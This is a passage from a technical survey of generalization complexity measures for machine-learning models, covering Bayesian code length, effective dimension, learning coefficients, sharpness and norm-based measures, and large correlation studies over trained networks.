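The formula comes from averaging the likelihood over the prior. Apart from constants, the integrand is the exponential of −½‖*y* − *Xw*‖² − (*A*/2)‖*w*‖². This exponent is quadratic in *w*, so the integral can be done exactly. The exponent's value at *ŵ* gives the second and third terms, and its matrix of second derivatives is −(*nH* + *A*·*I*), where *I* is the identity matrix. Integrating over *w* and including the prior's normalizing constant gives a factor of √(*A*/(*nhᵢ* + *A*)) for each direction. The last term is minus the logarithm of the product of these factors. It equals ½ ln det(*I* + *nH*/*A*), so we can call it the log-determinant term.

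The same number is also the prequential code length, as it is for any Bayesian learner. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) gives an expression for the total loss of these predictions on any sequence of examples, including for kernel versions of the method. *An Identity for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2011) relates the squared losses of ridge regression predicting one example at a time to the loss of the best predictor in hindsight.

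A code based on the true distribution would take 141.9 nats for 100 labels. The table shows how many more nats the model's code takes. The misfit is how much the squared-error term increases because the prior pulls the first weight below 0.5.

| | *n* = 100 | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit | 0.173 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Norm term, (*A*/2)‖*ŵ*‖² | 2.768 | 3.121 | 3.125 |
| Log-determinant term | 2.679 | 10.623 | 19.807 |
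| Total excess | 5.621 | 13.746 | 22.932 |
| Effective dimension, with *z* = *A*/*n* | 2.44 | 3.95 | 4.00 |
| Twice the learning coefficient | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hessian trace | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.31 |

In practice, the noise correlates slightly with the features by chance, so the model fits some of it. On average this shortens the code by half the effective dimension, or 1.22 nats at *n* = 100. If the true weights are random draws from the prior, this reduction exactly cancels the average misfit and norm term, leaving only the log-determinant term as the expected excess. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, interprets this term as the mutual information between weights and labels, which is how far the labels are expected to move the posterior from the prior.

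### Where each measure appears

At *n* = 100, the fitted first weight is 0.5 × 16/17 = 0.47 and the other weights are zero, so the separate norm term is 12.5 × 0.47², or about 2.8 nats.

The effective dimension is twice the slope of the log-determinant term with respect to ln *n*. The derivative is ½Σ*hᵢ*/(*hᵢ* + *A*/*n*), which is half the effective dimension with *z* = *A*/*n*. At *n* = 100, 1% more data adds about 0.012 nats to the term. Banerjee proves the same relation with the ratio of prior variance to noise variance in place of *n*. The two versions are equivalent here because the log-determinant term depends on *n* and *A* only through *n*/*A*.

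With fresh labels for the same inputs, the expected gap in loss is the effective dimension divided by *n*, or 0.024 nats at *n* = 100.

The learning coefficient appears when *n* is large. The 1 inside each logarithm then hardly matters, and the log-determinant term is close to

(*d*/2)·ln *n* + ½ ln det *H* − (*d*/2)·ln *A*,

where *d* = 4 is the number of weights. The learning coefficient λ is *d*/2 = 2, so it determines how fast the code length grows. Curvature contributes only the constant ½ ln det *H*, which is −1.39 nats, and the prior contributes another −6.44.

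These constants are too large to ignore at realistic sample sizes. At *n* = 100, λ·ln *n* alone is 9.21 nats, over three times the actual value of 2.68. With a million examples it is 27.63, and the actual value is 19.81. Even with the constants included, the approximation gives only 1.39 at *n* = 100, because the data barely constrain the weights of the two smallest features. The sampling estimator of Lau and colleagues has a similar problem. With *t* = 100 and γ = 25, perfect sampling would give 1.22, which is half the effective dimension, instead of the true λ of 2.

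Sharpness matters most when the prior is tight. Banerjee shows that

effective dimension ≤ 2 × log-determinant term ≤ *n*·tr(*H*)/*A*.

At *n* = 100 the three quantities are 2.44, 5.36 and 21.25, so the upper limit is loose. If *A* were 2,500 instead of 25, they would be 0.189, 0.200 and 0.213, and the Hessian trace would summarize the whole spectrum well.

The kernel eigenspectrum provides all the *hᵢ*, but calculating the norm term and the misfit also requires the target's coefficients.

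### Other quantities called effective dimension

Several authors have defined an effective dimension or parameter count from the same quantities, and the counts differ widely in this example. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treat the number of examples as an inverse temperature. Their "learning capacity", named after heat capacity, is −*n*² times the second derivative of the expected code length with respect to *n*. Here it is half the sum of the *squared* fractions *hᵢ*/(*hᵢ* + *A*/*n*), and doubling it gives an effective number of parameters. They also call 2λ, instead of λ, the "learning coefficient".

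Banerjee's count is twice the mutual information divided by ln *n*. *A scale-dependent notion of effective dimension* (Berezniuk, Figalli and colleagues, 2020) counts the small boxes needed to cover the model, where the Fisher matrix defines distance and the boxes shrink like 1/√*n*. Its formula rescales the Fisher matrix so that the average eigenvalue is 1, and does not involve the prior precision.

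| Count | *n* = 100 | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ*hᵢ*/(*hᵢ* + *A*/*n*) | 2.44 | 3.95 | 4.00 |
| Twice the learning capacity | 1.82 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Banerjee | 1.16 | 2.31 | 2.87 |
| Berezniuk and colleagues | 3.03 | 3.47 | 3.67 |

All four counts approach 4 as *n* grows, but Banerjee's reaches 3.9 only at about 10⁶⁸ examples. It divides the whole log-determinant term by ln *n*, so the effect of the constants from curvature and the prior shrinks very slowly. The first two counts use derivatives, which remove the constants. Two papers may therefore report values of "effective dimension" that differ by a factor of two or more for the same model and data.

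### Three regressions in different orders

The next table compares the original regression with two others, all with *n* = 100 and *A* = 25, to check whether the measures rank models in the same order.

| Feature variances | Hessian trace | Effective dimension | λ | Log-determinant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1/4, 1/16 | 5.31 | 2.44 | 2 | 2.68 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 3.20 | 2 | 3.22 |
| 250 (one feature) | 250 | 1.00 | 1/2 | 3.45 |

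The Hessian trace is lower for four equal features than for the original four, but the effective dimension and the log-determinant term are higher. The single strong feature has the lowest effective dimension and the highest log-determinant term. A well-determined direction adds almost 1 to the effective dimension however strong it is, but its contribution to the code length grows with the logarithm of its variance.

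The ranking by code length also depends on the amount of data. At *n* = 10,000 the log-determinant term is 5.76 for the single feature and 10.62 for the original regression, the reverse of their order at *n* = 100. The learning coefficient ranks the two correctly at *n* = 10,000 but not at *n* = 100.

### Changing one thing at a time

The following table starts from the original regression with *n* = 100 and makes one change in each column. When the features are multiplied by 10, the target function stays the same, so the true first weight falls to 0.05.

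| Measure | Original | Target doubled | Features × 10, *A* = 25 | Features × 10, *A* = 2,500 | First feature duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 0.471 | 0.941 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.343 |
| Hessian trace | 5.31 | 5.31 | 531 | 531 | 9.31 |
| Adaptive trace | 0.89 | 3.54 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Kernel eigenvalues | 4, 1, 1/4, 1/16 | Same | All × 100 | All × 100 | 8, 1, 1/4, 1/16, 0 |
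| Effective dimension | 2.44 | 2.44 | 3.95 | 2.44 | 2.47 |
| Learning coefficient | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-determinant term | 2.68 | 2.68 | 10.62 | 2.68 | 3.01 |
| Total excess code length | 5.62 | 14.44 | 10.65 | 5.62 | 4.53 |

Doubling the target doubles the norm and makes the code 8.8 nats longer, because the prior assigns lower probability to larger weights. The effective dimension stays the same, and so does the expected gap on the same inputs. A researcher who used the norm to predict that gap would wrongly expect it to grow.

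Multiplying the features by 10 without changing the prior has the same effect on the effective dimension and the log-determinant term as collecting 100 times as much data. The norm falls to about a tenth, while the effective dimension rises from 2.44 to 3.95. The gap on the same inputs also rises, so the norm now moves in the opposite direction to the gap. The smaller weights are misleading because the same prior allows much larger functions when the features are larger.

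If the prior precision rises to 2,500 at the same time, the model and its predictions stay the same. Only the norm, the Hessian trace and the kernel eigenvalues change, which shows that they depend on the units of the features. The effective dimension and the code length don't change, because they depend on the size of each eigenvalue relative to the prior precision. Banerjee proves more generally that the mutual information is the same in any coordinates for the weights, if the prior is converted too.

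Duplicating the first feature adds a fifth weight but no new function. Raising one copy's weight while lowering the other's by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero in that direction. This direction adds nothing to the learning coefficient, which agrees with the value (*d* − 1)/2 that Urdshals and colleagues give for a model with one redundant parameter. A Fisher-based count in *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) also tends to the largest rank of the Fisher matrix, here 4, rather than to the number of weights.

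The duplication still affects the finite-sample measures. Having two copies of the first feature doubles the prior variance of its total coefficient, which shortens the code by 1.1 nats because the target uses that feature. If the target used only the second feature, the duplication would lengthen the code by 0.33 nats.

In this model, each measure is a term, slope or summary of one code length, or an input to it. Their values differ, and how closely they agree depends on the prior, the target and the number of examples.

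### What fails in a deep network

The derivation requires a quadratic loss. Cross-entropy isn't quadratic in the weights even for a linear classifier, and squared error isn't in a deep network. The usual remedy is Laplace's approximation, which replaces the loss with its second-order expansion around one minimum. Shoham and colleagues point out that the log-determinant measure for deep networks comes from this approximation. MacKay used it in 1992 to split the log probability of the data into a fit term and a complexity penalty. *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (2019) calls his decomposition suggestive, but not a strong reason to interpret that probability as fit minus complexity in every application.

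The approximation can fail badly, for example when there is one weight with the same prior and an excess loss of *w*⁴ per example. The Hessian at the minimum is zero, so the log-determinant term is zero for any *n*. The exact integral gives 2.17 nats for a million examples and grows as about ¼ ln *n*, consistent with the learning coefficient of 1/4.

An expansion around one minimum also leaves out the other minima. Reordering the 100 hidden units in a layer gives 100! settings of the weights that compute the same function. If these minima are well separated, counting only one of them makes the code about 364 nats too long.

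The large-*n* formula also fails when *H* has a zero eigenvalue, because ln det *H* is then minus infinity. In the regression with a duplicated feature, the exact formula still works, since a zero eigenvalue adds ln 1 = 0. Leaving out the redundant direction fixes the large-*n* formula in this case, but the same fix doesn't work for a direction in which the loss rises like *w*⁴.

The number of well-determined directions can also vary with the parameter values of a single model. LaMont and Wiggins studied a mixture of two exponential decays with three free parameters. With 100 observations, the learning capacity was 1.5 when the two components were equally common, as expected for three parameters. It was 0.61 when one component was absent, because that component's decay rate then had no effect on the data. In linear regression the number is fixed, because the Hessian is the same at every setting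 of the weights.

Rescaling symmetry also makes the separate terms depend on which minimum one expands around. In the two-weight network from the discussion of sharpness, a prior with *A* = 25 gives a norm term of 25 nats at (1, 1) and 1,250 nats at (10, 0.1). Shoham and colleagues argue that good minima cannot be arbitrarily sharp under weight decay, as long as the network is not arbitrarily confident in its mistakes, because rescaling changes the penalty but not the likelihood. The exact code length averages over all the weights, so it does not require choosing a minimum, but it is a property of the model, the prior and the data rather than of one trained network.

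One can estimate a slope of the code length without a quadratic loss by measuring how the test loss falls as the training set grows. This works because the increase in expected code length from one more example is the expected loss on that example. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) used this method, training 100 models at each of about 15 sample sizes. For a wide residual network with 298,542 weights on CIFAR-10, it estimated a learning capacity of about 5,800, or 1.9% of the number of weights. The method needs held-out data, so its result is not a complexity measure in the strict sense. The networks were also trained in the ordinary way, while the identity between the increase in code length and the expected loss holds for Bayesian averages.

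Perhaps the most serious difference is that a deep network learns its features. In the regression, the sender and receiver know the features before any label arrives, and doubling the target leaves every *hᵢ* unchanged. Outside the kernel regime, the tangent kernel changes during training in response to the labels. Putting the trained network's eigenvalues into the formula therefore assumes that the receiver already has features that depend on labels it has yet to receive. The resulting code length is too short unless it includes the bits needed to send those features. A prequential code does not require sending them, but its length no longer splits into a norm term and a log-determinant term.

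## Correlation studies over many trained networks

Researchers have trained many networks, calculated complexity measures for each, and checked whether higher values go with larger generalization gaps. They use experiments because nobody can derive the relation between complexity and the gap for a deep network the way one can for a regression with four features. Three large studies of this kind appeared between 2019 and 2023, with networks that are small by current standards.

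### The 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues took seven training settings and tried three values of each. The settings were:

- depth (two, four or eight blocks of three convolutional layers)
- width
- batch size
- learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps
- optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps
- strength of the weight decay
- dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random

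They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of these values. Five repeats and further training on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, brought the total to over 10,000 networks. They calculated more than 40 measures and compared them with the gap between training and test error.

The stopping rule strongly affects the results of such a study. If every network trains for the same number of steps, those that train faster fit the training data more closely, and the training loss alone then predicts the generalization gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained each network until its cross-entropy reached 0.01, and discarded the fewer than 5% that never reached it. Small differences in the final loss remained, and even these predicted the gap better than the parameter norm did. They also left out data augmentation, because networks trained with it generalize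 better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01. Any measure that reflects the training loss would then seem to predict generalization just by distinguishing networks trained with augmentation from those trained without it.

### Three ways of scoring a measure

Kendall's tau compares the networks two at a time. A measure orders a pair correctly if the network with the higher value also has the larger generalization gap, and tau is the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order. A tau of 0.4 means the measure orders 70% of the pairs correctly.

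A measure can have a fairly high tau even if it captures little about generalization. In this collection, deeper networks had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues consider a hypothetical measure that detects a network's depth perfectly but is random among networks of equal depth. Its tau would be 0.362, nearly as high as those of some of the best measures in the study.

Their granulated score is designed to expose such cases. For batch size, they calculate tau within each of the 729 groups of three networks that differ only in batch size, then average over the groups. They do the same for the other six settings and average the seven results. The depth-based measure scores only 0.11 because it is useless for six of the seven settings.

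The third score comes from a test of conditional independence. For every pair of networks, Jiang and colleagues record which one has the higher value of the measure and which has the larger gap. They then calculate what fraction of the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap disappears once we know which has the higher value. To remove the influence of the settings, they repeat the calculation with up to two settings already known and keep the lowest result. A score of 0.05 means that the measure removes 5% of the uncertainty in the least favourable case.

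This score is meant to show whether a measure helps to explain the gap or merely changes along with it when a setting such as the batch size changes. Dziugaite and colleagues object that two settings are too few to settle this. If three or more settings influence both the measure and the gap, knowing two of them still leaves a misleading association. Knowing all seven would not help either, because nothing would be left to vary and every measure would score zero.

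### Which measures predicted the gap

The table shows the three scores for selected measures on CIFAR-10. The last two rows are benchmarks that use the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points.

| Measure | Tau | Granulated score | Independence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.559 | −0.482 | 0.042 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
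| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.022 |
| Worst-case sharpness, magnitude-aware | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| True gap with 2 points of noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |
| True gap with 5 points of noise | 0.438 | 0.256 | 0.050 |

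The spectral measures did worse than chance, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs wrongly, although the theorem behind the bound is correct. Distance from initialization also correlated negatively with the generalization gap, contrary to theories that favour solutions close to the starting weights. Jiang and colleagues suspected that weight decay was the cause, because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their starting values, but the correlation stayed negative among networks trained without it.

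The independence score ignores the direction of a correlation, so a measure that is reliably wrong can still score well. This is the only reason the spectral bound scores higher than the path norm. Jiang and colleagues write that magnitude-aware sharpness has the highest independence score overall, but their full results give a slightly higher one, 0.056, to a version of the spectral bound whose tau is −0.576.

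The table's measure of worst-case sharpness also includes a norm. Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%, and divided the norm of the weights by the size of that perturbation. When they left out the norm and used only the inverse of the perturbation size, the scores were almost the same, at 0.399 and 0.406. The norm therefore added almost nothing to sharpness as a predictor here, even though the PAC-Bayes bound requires both.

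The magnitude-aware form limits each weight's change in proportion to the weight's size, much like adaptive sharpness, and contains no norm. Its granulated score is higher than that of the true generalization gap with 2 points of noise added, which Jiang and colleagues call surprising, but its tau is far lower. Networks that differ in one setting often have similar gaps, so a little noise easily reverses their order. Noise matters less when the networks are very different. A full generalization bound built from the same perturbation size did badly, with scores of −0.158 and −0.059, so the success belongs to the sharpness measure rather than the theorem that inspired it.

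The averages conceal large differences between settings. The next table gives the average tau within groups of networks that differ in only one setting.

| Setting that varies | Parameter norm | Path norm | Spectral bound | Worst-case sharpness | Magnitude-aware sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.236 | 0.252 | −0.262 | 0.542 | 0.570 |
| Dropout | −0.516 | 0.270 | −0.762 | −0.359 | 0.148 |
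| Learning rate | 0.174 | 0.049 | −0.665 | 0.716 | 0.762 |
| Depth | 0.330 | 0.934 | −0.908 | 0.816 | 0.824 |
| Optimizer | 0.187 | 0.153 | −0.131 | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Weight decay | 0.124 | 0.338 | −0.073 | 0.591 | 0.741 |
| Width | −0.170 | 0.178 | −0.240 | 0.185 | 0.269 |

Depth alone accounts for about 43% of the path norm's granulated score, and the path norm is close to useless for predicting the effect of the learning rate. Most of the measures also predict the effect of dropout poorly. More dropout usually shrinks the generalization gap, but it also makes the weights larger, so the parameter norm predicts the opposite of what happens.

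Some measures from outside the usual debate also correlated fairly well with the generalization gap. The variance of the gradients at the end of training had a tau of 0.311 and a granulated score of 0.292, and its correlation was positive for all seven settings. Networks that took longer to bring the loss down to 0.1 tended to have smaller generalization gaps.

### How much the verdict depends on the design

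A measure's score can depend heavily on how the measure accounts for depth. The product of the layers' squared Frobenius norms scores −0.909 when only depth varies. Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that takes the *d*th root of this product, where *d* is the number of layers, and multiplies it by *d*. This version scores +0.913 for depth. Among networks of equal depth, each version is a strictly increasing function of the other, so they rank the networks identically and have the same scores for the other six settings. The overall tau is −0.297 for the plain product and 0.418 for the second version.

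A deeper network multiplies more factors together, so the plain product of layer norms mostly grows with depth while the generalization gap shrinks. Using the product or its root is only a choice of normalization, but it determines whether the measure appears to be among the better or worse predictors in the study. Claims that "norms" fail or succeed across architectures may therefore depend on the method used to combine the layers.

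The stopping rule for training can change which measure scores highest. Jiang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 analysis with networks trained only to a cross-entropy of 0.1. Magnitude-aware sharpness fell to 0.361 and 0.256 on the two scores, below the path norm's 0.389 and 0.345. One possible reason is that these networks start closer to the 10% training error at which the search for a perturbation stops.

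Over five training runs with the same settings, the granulated score of magnitude-aware sharpness averaged 0.512, with a standard deviation of 0.006. On SVHN, the score was 0.517. The rankings are therefore stable across random starts and, for this measure, across two datasets of small images, but they apply to one family of convolutional networks.

The 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning also compared measures using conditional mutual information, the quantity behind the independence score. Mouton later used the competition's networks to study margins, the distance from an example to the point where the network would change its prediction. In many cases a large margin did not correlate strongly with good generalization. Mouton then restricted the search for that point to the main directions in which the data vary. The resulting measure generally outperformed the other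 margin measures and the contemporary complexity measures in the comparison. It depends on where the decision boundary lies among the inputs, which none of the six families of measures describes directly.

### Judging a theory by its worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues agreed with much of this design, but they scored each measure by its worst case instead of its average. Under this standard, a theory has to predict the effect of every change within its scope.

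They trained 10 networks with different random seeds for each of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). They trained every network with the same optimizer and no dropout or weight decay, stopping at a cross-entropy of 0.01. About 300 of the 10,000 runs failed to train well enough and were left out.

They compare pairs of combinations that differ in one respect, such as a depth of three blocks versus four. With 10 networks on each side, there are 100 pairs of networks to order. For each comparison, a measure's sign error is the probability that it orders a pair of networks wrongly, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. (Without ties, the sign error equals (1 − tau)/2.) The measure's robust sign error is the highest of these over all the comparisons.

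Dziugaite and colleagues also dealt with noise that was not accounted for in the earlier study. A test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of the true gap, and when two networks have nearly equal gaps, their estimated gaps may be in the wrong order. They dropped such pairs and gave more weight to clear differences. This usually lowered the average sign errors, so noise had made many measures look worse than they were.

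None of the 24 measures did better than chance on robust sign error. Across more than 1.6 million ordered pairs, every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time.

Judging a measure by its worst sign error is a severe standard. The number of weights, for example, is the same for every random seed, so in any comparison where it changes, its sign error is close to 0 or 1, and a single change in the wrong direction is enough to give it the worst possible score. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope, and they also report the sign error that a measure stays below in 90% of comparisons. The method is mainly useful for showing where a measure fails.

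### Sample size, depth, width and learning rate

Most measures correctly predicted that the generalization gap shrinks as the training set grows. They succeeded partly because Dziugaite and colleagues divided every measure by the number of training examples before taking the square root, so a measure can fail only if the underlying quantity grows faster than the dataset. Some products of Frobenius norms did grow faster, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

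The effect of depth was much harder to predict. Every measure had a robust sign error of 1, and many failed in most comparisons. A few measures based on PAC-Bayes theory did better. One of them, an average-case sharpness with noise scaled to the size of each weight, worked well when depth rose from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily. On SVHN alone, the path norm predicted the effect of depth without error.

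The two studies disagree sharply about depth. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the path norm scored 0.934 when depth varied on CIFAR-10, which means it ordered only about 3% of pairs wrongly. When Dziugaite and colleagues varied depth on the same dataset, no measure did much better than a coin flip on average. They point out that most networks in the earlier study used dropout and that the ranges of the settings differed. Either difference could change how depth affects the measures and the generalization gap, but no experiment has separated the two explanations.

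For width, the robust sign errors were close to 1 for all measures, but there was little to predict because the networks had so many weights that widening them hardly changed the generalization gap. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons remained after the noisy ones were removed. Most measures also had weak correlations in the earlier study when only width varied, and noise may explain some of that weakness.

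In Dziugaite and colleagues' results, norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. In Jiang and colleagues' results, sharpness did best, the parameter norm was a weak guide, and the spectral product scored −0.722. The ranges of learning rates may explain part of the difference. With the optimizer that both studies used, Jiang and colleagues tried rates from 0.01 to 0.1, while Dziugaite and colleagues tried rates from 0.001 to 0.01, so the ranges share only the value 0.01.

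The two studies agree more about average performance than their conclusions suggest. In both, the path norm did comparatively well, as did sharpness measured relative to the size of the weights, while the product of spectral norms did badly. Neither study therefore shows that norm-based measures fail as a group, since the path norm is one of them.

The new method also identifies the conditions under which a measure fails. On SVHN, a PAC-Bayes measure that combines norm and sharpness had a sign error above 1% in only 10 comparisons of depth, all involving very wide networks with small learning rates and just 6,250 training examples. For width, 16 comparisons had such errors, all with the shallowest networks and large learning rates. A theorist can investigate specific failures like these more easily than an average.

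Dziugaite and colleagues also used each measure to predict the size of the gap instead of the order of two gaps. For each measure, they fitted a single straight line to all 1,000 combinations. Many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a constant prediction, and the path norm and the noise-based sharpness measures were among the best. So the measures contain information about the gap, even though in some settings each of them orders two networks wrongly every time.

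### Transformers and large image sets

By 2023, small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were no longer typical of practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and the same training examples, which is an easier test than comparing networks of different depths and widths. They mainly report test error and treat the generalization gap in an appendix. The two can behave differently because many of the networks were not trained to zero training error.

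The first set contained 56 vision transformers that another group had trained on ImageNet with various amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. Their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much the loss could rise if every weight moved by at most 0.2% of its size. With logit normalisation, the networks formed two clusters by this measure of sharpness, depending on whether units or layers had been randomly switched off during training, but the clusters didn't correspond to low and high test error. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

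The second set consisted of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, and 71 versions of it that another group had trained further on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings. Sharpness did not predict which versions had the lowest ImageNet error. On three collections of unusual images, including sketches and other artistic renderings, flatter networks consistently did worse.

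This last result concerns out-of-distribution error, which is error on data from a different source than the training data. It does not refute theories of the generalization gap, because they do not cover such data. But it is evidence against the common intuition that the loss at a flat minimum should stay low when the loss surface shifts slightly, whatever the cause of the shift.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the negative correlation to the learning rate. Fine-tuning with a high learning rate leads to flatter solutions, but it also changes more of the features CLIP had learned from its much larger original dataset, and those features help with unusual images.

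For the third set, Andriushchenko and colleagues took 50 of the 100 language models that another group had made by fine-tuning BERT, which Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The fine-tuning runs differed only in their random seed. All 50 models had similar error on ordinary test sentences, which left little for a measure to predict. Their error varied widely on sentences designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues, from 45% to 95% in one category. Kendall's tau between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04 on any test and was sometimes slightly negative.

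### Why the earlier correlations disappeared

Three differences from the older studies could account for these results: transformers, larger datasets, and ImageNet training that stopped well short of a minimum. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore went back to CIFAR-10. They trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%.

Among residual networks with the same data augmentation, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all the residual networks, the correlation largely disappeared, with values of 0.30 and −0.36 for two versions of adaptive sharpness. Transformers showed no strong positive correlation even among networks with the same augmentation, and one version had an overall correlation of −0.68. Networks with the same test error could differ in sharpness by a factor of ten. Small images, a familiar architecture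 and low training error were thus not enough to restore the correlation. Jiang and colleagues had excluded data augmentation, so they could not have found this failure.

Sharpness did correlate with the learning rate in these experiments. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size, learning rate and, in many networks, weight decay all affect the amount of random noise in the training steps. Studies that vary these settings one by one may therefore be testing a single effect several times.

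Magnitude-aware sharpness does very well on batch size, learning rate and weight decay, which are three of the seven settings averaged in the granulated score. If we count the three as one setting, the score for sharpness falls from 0.516 to 0.446, while the score for the path norm rises from 0.311 to 0.350. Sharpness still leads, but its lead shrinks by more than half.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 diagonal linear networks on a regression task in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Even a form of adaptive sharpness theoretically suited to this case had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only about 0.8 with the test loss.

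### What the scores imply about sameness

These studies compare each measure with the generalization gap but seldom with another measure. Two measures that correlate similarly with the gap may still correlate weakly with each other. In Jiang and colleagues' study, worst-case sharpness orders 30% of the pairs of networks wrongly and the path norm about 31%. The two measures could disagree with each other on as few as 1.4% of pairs, if their errors overlap as much as possible, or as many as 61%, if their errors never overlap. Kendall's tau between them could therefore be anything from −0.23 to 0.97.

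Correlation studies of this kind can prove that two measures differ, but not that they are the same. Two measures that ranked every network identically would have equal scores, so a real difference in scores shows that neither measure is a strictly increasing function of the other on these networks. The parameter norm orders about 46% of the pairs wrongly, so it must disagree with the path norm on at least 15% of them. The spectral bound and magnitude-aware sharpness must disagree on at least 51%.

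These studies also leave most of the six families untested. Jiang and colleagues' list contains many norms and forms of sharpness, but no kernel eigenspectrum, Hessian effective dimension or learning coefficient. Dziugaite and colleagues used a subset of that list, and Andriushchenko and colleagues studied only sharpness. The sampling estimator for the local learning coefficient did not appear until 2023. Maddox and colleagues measured correlations for effective dimension, but they used other networks and reported Pearson correlations with the test loss, so their results cannot be ranked against the scores in the tables above.

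## Experiments that change the training, the data or the measure

A measure may correlate with the generalization gap across trained networks only because the same training settings affect both. Researchers can test the measure more directly by changing the training in ways that hardly affect test error, by making the data harder, or by penalizing the measure during training. They can also use these experiments to tell two measures apart, because the measures must differ if a change affects one but not the other.

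### Three recipes with similar test error

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call a measure fragile if small changes to the training alter it drastically while the network performs about as well as before. Their main example is the path norm, which they chose because it is one of the stronger candidates. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on sets of 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One of the three training recipes used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. The other two used Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

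| Optimizer and learning rate | Typical path norm | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | About 100,000 at the start | Steady fall |
| Adam, 0.01 | About 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 at the start | Fall by a factor of about 10,000 |

Zhang and Louis plot the path norm divided by the square root of the number of examples, so the plotted value would fall by a factor of 22 over this range even if the path norm stayed constant. Under Adam at 0.001, the path norm itself fell by a factor of about 450.

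Networks with similar test errors can still compute different functions. Two networks can each misclassify 8% of the pictures but disagree about which ones, and one may be more complex than the other. A tenfold change in the learning rate is also not especially small. Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond when the training changes the function. Still, the path norm cannot be a good guide to the gap across these recipes if values that differ by a factor of up to a million occur with similar errors.

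They suggest a cause by analogy with linear regression. With more features than examples, many solutions fit the data, and a training method may favour the one with the smallest sum of |*wᵢ*|^*p*, for some *p* between 1 and 2. In related work, they showed that a norm built from |*wᵢ*|^*r* keeps moving in one direction as the data grow if *r* is below 2(*p* − 1), but levels off if *r* is above it. For example, the sum of absolute values (*r* = 1) keeps moving when *p* = 2, where the threshold is 2, but levels off when *p* = 1.2, where the threshold is 0.4. The same norm can therefore have different learning curves, depending on which solution the training favours. This explanation of the ResNet-50 curves is a conjecture.

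### Drift after the training error reaches zero

The path norm also keeps changing after a network classifies every training picture correctly. With momentum SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the network reached that point after about 27 passes through the data. Its path norm was then near 500 and declined slowly. With Adam at the same rate, it took about 114 passes, and the path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the whole run, still increasing after the training error reached zero. The parameter norm and the distance from initialization also kept growing under Adam but stayed level under SGD. Unlike the norms, the inverse of the margin settled near a minimum under both optimizers.

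Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps scaling up the logits. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the path norm divided by the margin rose too, and scaling the logits through the output layer multiplies both by the same number, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Another possible cause is normalization layers, which rescale a layer's outputs to a standard size. ResNet-50 uses them throughout, and the weights in front of such a layer can grow without affecting the logits.

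### Two learning-rate schedules for one predictor

In a scale-invariant network, such as one with suitable normalization layers, multiplying all the trainable weights by a positive number *c* leaves the function unchanged. The gradient of the loss at *cw* is 1/*c* times the gradient at *w*, because a step of a given length is a smaller relative change to larger weights.

Two very different training runs can therefore produce the same predictor. Without momentum, each step of the first run multiplies the weights by α = 1 − ηλ and subtracts η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. The second run has no weight decay, and its learning rate grows by a factor of 1/α² per step. After *t* steps, its weights are exactly 1/α^*t* times those of the first run, so the two networks compute the same function at every step. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the second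 network's parameter norm is 148 times as large after 100,000 steps. Zhang and Louis prove a version with momentum, building on 2019 work by Li and Arora.

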